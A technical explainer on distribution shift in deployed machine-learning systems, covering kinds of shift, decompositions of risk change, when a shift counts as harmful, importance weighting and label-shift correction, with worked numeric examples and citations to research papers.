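# Distribution shift in deployed AI: telling the changes that matter from those that do not

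## What distribution shift is and when a shift counts as relevant

Distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers used to train or test a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. For example, spammers invent new kinds of message after a spam filter's builders have collected their examples. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings is used in a noisy kitchen. A hospital changes how its staff record a disease. Such differences occur in nearly every deployment, and many do no damage. Identifying the damaging ones takes some care, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on the system's errors.

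### What can change

X is the input to a system (an image, a patient record, a message) and Y is the correct output (the object in the image, the diagnosis, "spam" or "not spam"). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every pair of input and output. A model f is a fixed rule that turns an input x into a prediction f(x). A loss function measures how bad the prediction is when the correct output is y. The simplest, 0-1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's risk, R(f), is its expected loss over P(X,Y), so with 0-1 loss the risk is the error rate.

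Distribution shift means that the source distribution P_S(X,Y), which the training or validation data come from, differs from the target distribution P_T(X,Y), which the deployment data come from. The model stays fixed while the data change.

Probability theory offers two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the distribution of the output given the input, and P(X|Y) the distribution of the input given the output. The standard kinds of shift follow from asking which factor moves:

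- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes, so the same input calls for a different output.
- Reward shift: for an agent that learns from rewards, the reward for the same state, action and next state changes.

In Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Amos Storkey illustrates covariate shift with a model that predicts lung cancer five years ahead from a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk that goes with a given habit. Label shift occurs when flu becomes more common among a clinic's patients during flu season but its symptoms stay the same. A new guideline that lowers the threshold for a diagnosis produces concept shift, because the same blood test result now calls for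 a different label. Reward shift needs a different set of variables. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in one of five parts of a single step between an agent and its environment.

Real changes are seldom purely covariate shift or purely label shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a medical example. During an epidemic, the prevalence of a disease changes, but mutations and partly effective vaccines can also change its symptoms. When both change, neither the covariate-shift assumption nor the label-shift assumption holds.

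### The same names for different things

The terms listed above are not fully standard. Storkey, for example, calls label shift "prior probability shift". Two 2025 surveys that connect distribution shift with safety also divide the field in different ways.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write for engineers who have to argue that a vehicle or robot is safe enough to deploy. They group label shift and concept shift as "semantic" shifts, and describe label shift as a new class that appears after training. That stretches the definition of label shift, which holds P(X|Y) fixed, because a class with no source examples has no source P(X|Y). They also list a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit as a cause of covariate shift. This seems misclassified by their own definition, because a reading of 30 that used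 to mean frost now means a hot day, so the relation between input and output has changed too.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts shifts by cause into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. Covariate shift appears there as "individual selection bias", with the same formula. Concept shift is not one of the three families, and the paper's example of a bird classifier shows why. In the training photographs, nearly all waterbirds have water behind them, but in deployment some stand on land. The relationship between the whole photograph and the correct label stays the same, while the relationship between the background and the label changes. The same shift therefore counts as covariate shift if X is the full image and as concept shift if X is the background feature the classifier relies on.

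So the name of a shift depends partly on what we choose to count as the input. When two papers reach different conclusions about whether a method copes with "concept shift", it is worth checking whether their formulas define the term the same way before looking for a deeper disagreement.

### How a shift reaches the risk

The effect of a shift on a fixed model has an exact accounting, which takes three lines. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the probabilities of input x in the source and the target. Let e_S(x) be the model's expected loss at x in the source, averaged over the outputs that go with x there, and let e_T(x) be the same quantity in the target. The risk is the average of these losses over the inputs:

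R_S(f) = Σ p_S(x) e_S(x)

R_T(f) = Σ p_T(x) e_T(x)

Subtract the first from the second, then add and subtract Σ p_T(x) e_S(x). That extra quantity is the risk the model would have if the inputs came from the target while the outputs still followed the source relation. Regrouping gives

R_T(f) − R_S(f) = Σ [p_T(x) − p_S(x)] e_S(x) + Σ p_T(x) [e_T(x) − e_S(x)]

(For continuous inputs, the sums become integrals.) The first term is the effect of changed inputs, and the second is the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outputs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) base the diagnostic method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* on this identity and call the second term "outcome shift".

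An invented example makes the first term concrete. Suppose 90% of a camera's images come from daytime and 10% from night, and a change of working hours makes it half and half. Nothing else changes. Two models have the same error rate before the shift:

| Model | Error by day | Error by night | Source risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 7% | 15% |
| B | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

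For model A the first term is (0.5 − 0.9) × 0.05 + (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.25 = 0.08, and the error rate more than doubles. For model B the two parts cancel exactly. The differences p_T(x) − p_S(x) always add up to zero, so if a model's expected loss is the same at every input, no change in the input distribution can change its risk. Risk rises when probability moves from inputs where the model does well to inputs where it does badly. Someone who compared only the two models' average error on source data would have had no reason to prefer B.

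The second term depends on the model just as much. If "yes" is the right answer for an input 90% of the time in the source and 60% in the target, the error rate on that input rises from 10% to 40% for a model that predicts "yes" but falls from 90% to 60% for one that predicts "no". Because the term is weighted by p_T(x), even a complete reversal of the right answer changes the total error little if the affected inputs rarely occur after deployment.

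Either term can be negative, so the two can offset each other. For example, easier inputs may hide the errors caused by a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The error rate can therefore stay the same despite two large, opposing changes, which may not remain in balance.

This identity has no separate term for label shift, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Label shift usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), so its effect is spread over the two terms. Factorising the joint distribution as P(Y)P(X|Y) makes the effect clearer. Under pure label shift, the change in risk is Σ [p_T(y) − p_S(y)] c(y), where c(y) is the model's expected loss on cases whose true output is y and stays fixed. If the model has the same error rate on every class, label shift does not change its overall error rate.

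However, the loss e_S(x) is defined only for inputs that can occur in the source. If the target contains other inputs, any value assigned to e_S(x) there leaves the total correct, because it is added in one term and subtracted in the other, but the split between the two terms becomes arbitrary. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are common in both source and target. Their decomposition has three terms: one for familiar inputs that are harder than the source average, one for a changed relation on shared inputs, and one for poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

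In one worked example, a model that predicts employment from census data reaches 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% in Maryland. The drop could occur because Maryland has more people of the kind the model already predicted poorly, in which case giving such people more weight in the West Virginia data may help. It could also occur because people with the same recorded characteristics are employed at different rates in the two states. Then new labelled data from Maryland, or extra features, may be necessary. The best practical reason to work out how much of the drop comes from each cause is that the two call for different remedies.

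Even with full overlap, the split depends on a convention about which change comes first. Changing the relation before the inputs would generally alter the two terms but not their sum. It is safest to use the terms as a guide to where to look, and to treat only the total as independent of the convention.

### When a shift counts as relevant

Podkopaev and Ramdas draw the conclusion that matters for anyone running a deployed system: for raising alarms, the critical distinction is between harmful and benign shifts, and the distinction between covariate and label shift is secondary. They call a shift harmful when

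R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε

where ε is a tolerance that the user sets in advance. A shift that lowers the risk, or raises it by less than ε, is benign.

In one of their illustrations, two classes of points form round clouds in the plane, one centred two units to the left of zero and the other two units to the right. The share of the right-hand class falls from 70% to 30%. Any reasonable statistical test would detect this change quickly, but a classifier that splits the plane at zero misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its risk stays the same. In a second illustration, the inputs drift towards one corner of a square but the boundary between the classes does not move, and a model that learned the boundary well keeps working.

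Whether a shift counts as harmful can depend on how the tolerance is defined. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 13%. The shift is benign under an absolute tolerance of five percentage points or a fixed floor of 80% accuracy. It is harmful under a relative tolerance of 20%, because the error has grown by 30%. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for all three forms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the absolute form, applies it to the average risk since deployment began, and uses it on language models as well as image classifiers.

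The requirement can also concern particular groups rather than the average over everybody. Singh and colleagues imagine a model for predicting unplanned hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically overall, yet still conceal a serious decline for one group of patients. Their method asks a domain expert to set in advance the smallest group worth checking and the smallest decline worth reporting, because staff who get frequent alarms about trivial changes learn to ignore alarms. Safety engineers have other kinds of requirements, such as limits on the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself.

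A shift is relevant (or harmful) if it raises a given model's risk beyond a stated tolerance or breaks a stated safety requirement. Otherwise it is irrelevant (or benign), however easy it is to detect. Whether a shift is relevant therefore depends on the model and the requirement as well as the shift itself. The move to night-time images was harmful for model A and benign for model B, and a user who could tolerate 15% error would call it benign for both.

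*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) extends the argument to catastrophic failures. It rejects any general rule that a greater distance between distributions means a greater risk, since the outcome depends on which features changed, which behaviours matter for safety and how robust the system is. For average loss, the distance between the input distributions limits the size of the first term in the identity, because little probability can move between inputs when the distributions are close. The distance does not predict how near a particular model will come to that limit.

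The definition compares a model's current risk with its past risk, so a shift that leaves the risk unchanged counts as benign even if it makes a much better model possible. This convention is right for an alarm, but a team deciding whether to retrain for higher accuracy would want to ask whether a better model is now possible.

### Where the terms come from

The idea that a shift's effect depends on the model is as old as the modern literature. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), to which Storkey traces the term "covariate shift", concerns fitting a statistical model when the training inputs follow a different distribution from the target inputs. Under the same shift, ordinary unweighted fitting is best if the model family contains the true relationship between inputs and outputs. If the family is too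 simple to contain it, the best procedure for large samples is to weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the target data than in the training data.

A 2006 workshop at the NIPS conference on machine learning led to the 2009 volume, which named the wider phenomenon "dataset shift". In the volume's opening chapter, Storkey emphasized Shimodaira's second case. A correct model of P(Y|X) gives the right prediction for a person with given smoking habits whatever other people's habits are, so covariate shift gives no reason to change the model. But it can be a reason to change a straight line fitted to curved data, because the best line depends on where along the curve the inputs fall.

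This claim is only about which model to use, though, and the risk can still change. If outcomes are inherently less predictable for some inputs and those inputs become more common, even a perfect model makes more errors. In the identity, e_S(x) is then entirely noise that no model could remove, but the first term is still positive. Retraining would not help, but a user with a strict error tolerance would still want to know that errors had increased.

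Dario Amodei and colleagues brought the subject into AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which lists robustness to distributional change among its research problems. Their running example is a cleaning robot that learned to clean factory floors and then uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. When a model moves from its training distribution to a different one, they want it to often perform well and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human help. They were wary of relying on the covariate-shift assumption to achieve this, writing that it is strong and untestable, so a system that depends on it could fail without anyone noticing.

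## Changes in the inputs

Under covariate shift, a fixed model's expected loss at a given input stays the same. Call it e(x). Only the first term of the risk identity remains:

R_T(f) − R_S(f) = Σ [p_T(x) − p_S(x)] e(x)

The chapter "Environment and Distribution Shift" in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The pictures look very different, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat". The chapter recommends the covariate-shift assumption when the inputs cause the output. The assumption is also reasonable when the new cases differ only because someone selected them by inputs the model can see, as when a clinic begins to admit older patients and the model knows each patient's age.

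### The same model under several shifts

Suppose a model that reads scanned forms makes errors on 2% of typed forms (type A) and 20% of handwritten forms (type B). In the source data, 90% of forms are typed (85% in an old typeface and 5% in a new one), and the model reads both typefaces equally well. The table gives the size of each shift as total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

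| Target data | Mix of A and B | Size of shift | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90/10 | 0 | 3.8% |
| Much more handwriting | 50/50 | 0.4 | 11% |
| A little more handwriting | 80/20 | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| No handwriting | 100/0 | 0.1 | 2% |
| The two typefaces swap shares | 90/10 | 0.8 | 3.8% |

For the 50/50 mix, the formula gives (0.5 − 0.9) × 0.02 + (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.20 = 0.072, which is the rise from 3.8% to 11%. One shift of size 0.1 raises the error rate by 1.8 percentage points, and another of the same size lowers it by the same amount. The largest shift in the table leaves the error rate unchanged because it only changes the mix of A cases, which all have the same 2% error rate.

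Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove a lemma that explains this pattern. They define the mistake region M as the set of all input-output pairs that the model gets wrong. The error rate is simply the probability of M, so

drop in accuracy = P_T(M) − P_S(M)

Moving probability among correctly handled cases has no effect, and neither does moving it from one mistake to another. In the source, mistakes on typed forms make up 1.8% of all cases and mistakes on handwritten forms 2%. With a 50/50 mix, these shares become 1% and 10%. Nguyen and colleagues write the lemma with the ratio of target to source probability, which requires that every pair in the target can also occur in the source. With the difference used above, this condition is unnecessary. Because M consists of pairs, the lemma also holds when the relation between inputs and outputs changes.

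The lemma also gives an exact bound on the harm that a shift of a given size can do. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, and M is one such event, so accuracy cannot fall by more than this distance. (Nguyen and colleagues state the bound with an extra factor of two, which makes it looser than necessary.) But the bound is usually far above the actual harm. It allows a 40-point drop for the 50/50 mix, where accuracy falls by 7.2 points, and an 80-point drop for the change of typeface, where accuracy does not fall.

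The same mismatch appears in real data. Nguyen and colleagues tested pretrained classifiers for tabular data on 14 shifts. On Adult Income, a census dataset, the shifted data came from women. High incomes were rarer among them, so a guess of "low income" was right more often. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 standard detectors in the comparison raised an alarm almost every time. On Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest at a location, accuracy fell by 83.5 points when the data came from other elevations.

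### Importance weighting

If e(x) stays the same, labelled source data can be used to estimate the risk on the target. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) gives

R_T(f) = Σ p_T(x) e(x) = Σ p_S(x) w(x) e(x), with w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

The last sum is the average loss over the source distribution, with each loss weighted by w(x). This method, called importance weighting, requires labeled data from the source but only unlabeled inputs from the target, which are usually much easier to collect.

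When the mix changes to 50/50, each typed form gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each handwritten form a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose the developers have 1,000 labelled source forms, with 18 errors among the 900 typed ones and 20 among the 100 handwritten ones. The weighted error rate is (18 × 0.56 + 20 × 5)/1,000 = 11%, which is the correct target risk, and calculating it requires no labelled target forms.

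The price is precision. If the handwritten sample had happened to contain 25 errors rather than 20, the estimate of source error would rise by only half a point, but the estimate of target error would rise by 2.5 points. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Here it is 1,000²/2,778 = 360, or 36% of the original sample. (The formula uses only the weights, so it is a rule of thumb that ignores how much the losses vary.)

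Correcting for a harmless shift can discard even more of the information in the data, with no benefit. When the two typefaces swap shares, the weights are 0.06 for the old typeface, 17 for the new one and 1 for handwriting, and the effective sample size falls to 7%. Treating all typed forms as one group would avoid this loss, because their average weight is exactly 1.

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this result for training. In their model, the source inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and only one coordinate helps to predict the output. The target density tilts along each coordinate j by an amount τ_j between −1 and 1. Weighting on all coordinates multiplies the leading term of the trained predictor's excess risk by 1 + τ_j²/3 for every irrelevant coordinate that shifts, even when errors in the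 weights are negligible. Ten irrelevant coordinates with τ_j = 0.9 make this term about eleven times larger. If the relevant coordinate has shifted, training without weights leaves the simple predictor in their example with an error that no amount of source data removes.

They address this by learning a compact representation of the input that keeps what predicts the output, and computing the weights from that representation. On Moon, a synthetic dataset, this method reached 91% accuracy. With the same representation, training without weights reached 85%, and weights computed from the raw inputs reached 82%.

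### Where weighting breaks

Weighting cannot help with inputs that never occur in the source, because p_S(x) is zero there and the weight is infinite or undefined. Suppose 10% of the target forms are phone photographs, which were absent from the source, and the rest are half typed and half handwritten. The typed and handwritten forms contribute 9.9 points to the error rate. The photographs could add anything from 0 to 10 points, and the source data contain no evidence about how many. This problem is called support mismatch, and it is why Cai and colleagues give rare and unseen inputs a separate term in their decomposition.

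Dive into Deep Learning describes a costly case of missing data. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Samples from healthy older men were hard to get, so the company used students as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. The textbook describes this as extreme covariate shift that conventional methods were unlikely to correct. The problem seems worse than covariate shift, because nearly every older man in the study was ill, while many of the older men who would take the test are healthy. Weighting older men more heavily in training would only have given more weight to the sick ones.

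Inputs that are rare in the source cause a milder form of the same problem. If handwritten forms made up 1% of the source instead of 10%, their weight for a 50/50 target would be 50, and 1,000 labelled forms would be worth about 40. The weights can also be unbounded. When a bell-shaped distribution moves by one standard deviation, the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in one tail. For large samples, the effective sample size is then 37% of the actual size, and it drops to 2% for a move of two standard deviations. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the theory assumes the weights are either bounded or known exactly.

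Capping the weights reduces variance but adds some bias. So does raising them to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), which Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) study in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. With λ = ½, the weights in the 50/50 example become 0.75 and 2.24. The effective sample size rises from 36% to 80%, but after rescaling, the weighted data represent a 75/25 mix, so the estimated error rate is 6.5% instead of 11%.

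The weights also have to be estimated. A standard method pools equal numbers of source and target inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. An input's weight is the odds the classifier gives that it came from the target. If there are 1,000 forms from each side, and 500 of the 600 handwritten ones come from the target, the odds for a handwritten form are 5 to 1, so its weight is 5. The classifier has to capture every difference between the two sets of inputs, even those unrelated to the output. Jiao and colleagues bound how much this step adds to the final risk. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound shrinks like m^(−β/(2β+p)), where m is the number of examples used to estimate the weights, p is the number of input dimensions and β is the smoothness of the log ratio. For β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data in 5 dimensions and 2^52 times as much in 100. Actual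 performance can be much better than a bound, but the dependence on dimension is a good reason to distrust weights computed from raw images.

Estimation is also hard when source and target are far apart. A classifier that separates them perfectly produces extreme odds, which are a poor guide to the true odds. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites telescoping ratio estimation for differences too large to estimate in a single step. This method splits the change into a chain of smaller ones.

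### When reweighted training helps

Shimodaira showed that weights improve training mainly when the model is too simple for the task. Suppose a second model predicts how long a clerk needs to process a form, and the true averages are 10 minutes for typed forms and 20 for handwritten ones. A model that can give only one number for all forms learns 11 from the source. With weights it learns 15, which is the best single number for a 50/50 target and cuts the avoidable squared error from 41 to 25. A model that can give a separate number for each type learns 10 and 20 with or without weights, which change only the noise in its estimates.

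For models that can represent the truth, Shimodaira compared unweighted fitting only with weighted fitting. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that, with enough data, no algorithm can beat ordinary maximum likelihood fitted to the source data by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The shift can still increase the error. In their linear regression example, the source inputs have mean zero and unit variance in d dimensions, and the target inputs have mean α and variance σ². The excess risk is then proportional to (‖α‖² + σ²d)/n for n examples. With ten inputs, unit variance and a target centred ten units away, the shift makes the excess risk eleven times as large, and weighting cannot remove the increase.

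Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, which would make weighting unnecessary for them. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) stresses that misspecification does occur in practice. The theorem does not settle whether large models need weighting, because it assumes that the data determine the parameters, which is generally false for networks with more parameters than examples.

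Experiments on neural networks suggest that importance weights often matter little. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical explanation. The effect fades when a network can classify all its training examples correctly, because it can then push every example's loss towards zero, whatever the weights. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of the effect, so the strength of the correction depends on an unrelated setting. However, these experiments weighted whole classes, so they are only indirect evidence about weights that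 vary with the input.

Even a model that is too simple may do better without full weighting when data are scarce. Zhang, Xie and Zhang predicted birth weight with a linear model, using US birth records from 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. At all four sample sizes they tried, from 50 to 200 births, full weighting gave larger errors than no weighting. An average of models trained with different values of λ did best. In their simulations with a misspecified model, unweighted fitting was most competitive when samples were small and noisy, and stronger weighting helped more as the noise fell.

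## Changes in the relation between inputs and outputs

Importance weighting works only if the old labels are still right for their inputs. When P(Y|X) changes, a model trained on more source data just learns the old relation more precisely. The best response depends on why the relation changed, and there are three common reasons.

### Three ways the relation can change

Classes can become more or less common. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic where 0.1% of patients have pneumonia in August and many more have it in January. This is label shift: the disease looks the same in both months, but a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia in January, because more of the people who cough have it. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of illness by the same factor for every patient:

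new odds = old odds × [p_T(ill) / p_T(healthy)] ÷ [p_S(ill) / p_S(healthy)]

The right answer for the same input can also change. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting whether a household receives food stamps. American states have different eligibility rules, so a household of a given size and income may qualify in one state but not in another. This is concept shift in the strict sense. It is usually called "concept drift" when the change happens over time, though many authors use both terms for any change in P(Y|X), including label shift.

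Finally, the relation can appear to change because a variable that nobody recorded has changed. If U is the unrecorded variable, then

P(Y|X) = Σ_u P(u|X) P(Y|X,u)

A change in P(u|X) alters P(Y|X) even if P(Y|X,u) stays the same. Cai and colleagues created this situation for their employment model by removing education from the census data. Suppose that among people of a certain age, 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates have jobs, in both West Virginia and Maryland. If 20% of these people are graduates in West Virginia and 60% in Maryland, their employment rates are 46% and 58%. The best single guess is then "not employed" in West Virginia and "employed" in Maryland, although education has the same effect in both states. A model that guesses "not employed" in Maryland too is wrong about 58% of these people there, while a model with an education column would be wrong about 34%.

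A state's eligibility rule is technically an unrecorded variable too, but unlike education, it does not vary within source data from one state. West Virginia has both graduates and non-graduates, so a model trained on its data can learn what education does. All households in a state are subject to the same rule, so a column for the rule would contain a single value, and the model could learn nothing from it about other states.

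### What the direction of causation suggests

A change that acts only on a cause should not alter how the cause produces its effect, so covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the output. If the output causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, a change in how common the disease is should leave P(X|Y) unchanged, so label shift is the more natural assumption. Lipton and colleagues credit this connection to a 2012 paper by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues.

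Reddy and colleagues express the same idea with causal graphs in which the distribution of a hidden variable U changes. The result is label shift if U affects only Y and Y causes X, and covariate shift if U affects only X and X causes Y. If U affects both, then P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change together, which they consider the usual situation. In one of their simulations, Y rose with X in every environment, but a regression line through the pooled data sloped downwards because U differed between environments. Adding a recorded variable that carried information about U improved predictions in new environments.

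Many datasets also include both causes and effects of the output among their inputs. A patient's record may list causes of a disease, such as age and smoking, next to its symptoms. Of 16 tabular datasets in recent benchmarks, Reddy and colleagues count 11 in which the inputs cause the output and 5 that also contain some of its effects.

Causal direction is a good starting point for identifying the type of shift, but the developer also has to find out what changed. A disease causes its symptoms, which suggests label shift, but if a clinic starts to select patients by an input that the model can see, the result is covariate shift. Label shift is also the wrong assumption if a mutation changes the symptoms.

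### Correcting for label shift

Label shift is the easiest of the three to correct, because the whole change comes down to one number per class. The method of Lipton and colleagues needs labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs:

1. Split the labelled source data in half and train a classifier on one half.
2. Run the classifier on the other half and record its confusion matrix C. The entry C_ij is the share of cases that the classifier puts in class i and that truly belong to class j.
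3. Run the classifier on the target inputs and record μ_i, the share that it puts in class i.
4. Solve the equations μ_i = Σ_j C_ij w_j for the weights w_j = p_T(j) / p_S(j). Multiplying each weight by the class's source frequency gives its new frequency.
5. Set any negative weights to zero, then retrain the classifier with each source example weighted according to its class.

The equations hold because the classifier's predictions depend only on X. If the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the classifier's rate of each kind of error within that class also stays the same.

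In the pneumonia story, the classifier flags 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. Suppose that of 100,000 patients in August, 100 were ill, and the classifier flagged 60 of them along with 40 healthy people. It therefore catches 60% of the ill and wrongly flags 0.04% of the healthy. If q is the share of January patients who are ill, then

0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q) = 0.05

so q is 8.3%. The classifier's own figure of 5% was too low, as Lipton and colleagues suspected it would be. The weights are 83 for ill patients and 0.92 for healthy ones. If a given X-ray meant a 1% chance of pneumonia in August, the same X-ray means a 48% chance in January.

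The classifier must tell the classes apart for this to work, though it can be inaccurate. With two classes, the calculation divides by the difference between the flag rates for the ill and the healthy, which is about 0.6 here. For a poor classifier that flags 30% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, an error of one percentage point in the observed flag rate would move the estimated share of ill patients by ten points. In general, the bound on the squared error of the weights grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of C. The closer σ is to zero, the closer the equations are to having no unique solution. If σ is too small, the algorithm leaves all weights at 1.

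This bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions, a large advantage over estimating P_T(X)/P_S(X) directly. Lipton and colleagues compared their method with kernel mean matching, an older method that estimates the weights by matching input distributions. On handwritten digits with artificial label shifts, their method's error fell faster as the dataset grew, and the older method became too slow beyond about 8,000 examples. They also advise collecting equal numbers of training examples from each class when developers can choose them, since very large weights make the estimates noisier.

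The calculation also requires that every class in the target occur in the source and that P(X|Y) stay the same. Suppose January's pneumonia leaves fainter marks on X-rays, so that the classifier catches 40% of cases instead of 60%. The true share of ill patients is then 12.4%, but the calculation still returns 8.3%. As a check, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source inputs with the estimated weights and comparing them with the target inputs. A large mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a close match is only weak evidence for it, because unlabelled data are generally not enough to distinguish label shift from other changes.

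### Dividing up a drop in performance

With some labelled target data, a developer can measure how much of a drop comes from the inputs and how much from the relation. The three-term decomposition of Cai and colleagues relies on a shared distribution h(x), which gives most weight to inputs that are common on both sides:

h(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / [p_S(x) + p_T(x)]

The change in risk is then:

R_T(f) − R_S(f) = Σ [h(x) − p_S(x)] e_S(x) + Σ h(x) [e_T(x) − e_S(x)] + Σ [p_T(x) − h(x)] e_T(x)

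The outer terms are effects of changed inputs, and the middle term is the effect of a changed relation.

Cai and colleagues estimate the model's risk on h under the old and new relations using the same kind of source-versus-target classifier as importance weighting, but with its probabilities instead of its odds. With equal sample sizes, each source case gets a weight proportional to its estimated probability of being a target case, and each target case gets a weight proportional to its estimated probability of being a source case. The weighted average loss over the source cases estimates the risk under the old relation, and the weighted average over the target cases estimates the risk under the new one. These weights cannot exceed 1 before rescaling, so the method avoids the very large ratios that cause problems in ordinary importance weighting.

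In an invented example, young people make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and old people make up the rest. The model's error rate stays at 10% for the young but rises from 20% to 30% for the old. Its overall error rate rises from 12% to 26%. The shared distribution is half young and half old. Of the 14-point increase, 3 points come from the shift from source to shared inputs, 5 from the changed relation, and 6 from the shift from shared to target inputs. In the two-term identity, which weights the changed relation by the target inputs, the changed relation accounts for 8 of the 14 points.

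For the employment model without an education column, the three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, and the middle term had a standard error of about one point. When Cai and colleagues added the education column back and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

Cai and colleagues also tested two shifts in the inputs alone. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under did much worse on the general population. Almost all of the loss, 17.2 points, fell in the third term, which covers inputs that are rare or absent in the source. Training on a new sample of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the other test, the training data included all ages but had too many young people, and the terms were 2.0, 0.3 (the relation term) and 5.2. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The third term was the largest in both tests,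 although only the first needed new data. They accept that the division between the two input terms is partly arbitrary. The relation term was close to zero in both tests, which is a more useful result.

How much of a loss is attributed to a changed relation also depends on what counts as the input. Cai and colleagues examined a land-use classifier trained on satellite images taken before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Using the network's internal features as the input, they attributed 7.4 points of lost accuracy to changed inputs and almost nothing to a changed relation. They then tried DANN, a method that trains a network to produce features that look alike on source and target images. The loss attributed to changed inputs fell to 1.7 points, but the loss attributed to the relation between features and labels rose to 5.3 points, leaving the total drop almost the same.

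### Which kind dominates in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to census and traffic data. They considered 169 pairs of source and target, mostly different states or cities, in which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. The changed relation between inputs and outputs accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction), and for more than 60% of the drop in 70.2% of them.

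They studied seven shifts in more detail, with 22 algorithms and 200 settings for each. The last column of the table gives R², a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy.

| Prediction task | Shift | Drop (points) | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
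| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by changing the mix of ages. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well only in the two cases where the shift was mainly a change in the inputs. When the relation between inputs and outputs changes, picking the model that scores best on source data is a much less reliable way to find the best one for deployment.

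Their sample contains only large drops, so it is evidence about what makes shifts harmful, not about how often relations change. The percentages also depend on the convention for dividing the drop, but with shares as high as 89% or 100%, another convention probably would not reverse the conclusion. A revised version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), again found that changed relations were the most common kind of shift. Methods designed for robustness did no better overall than ordinary ones.

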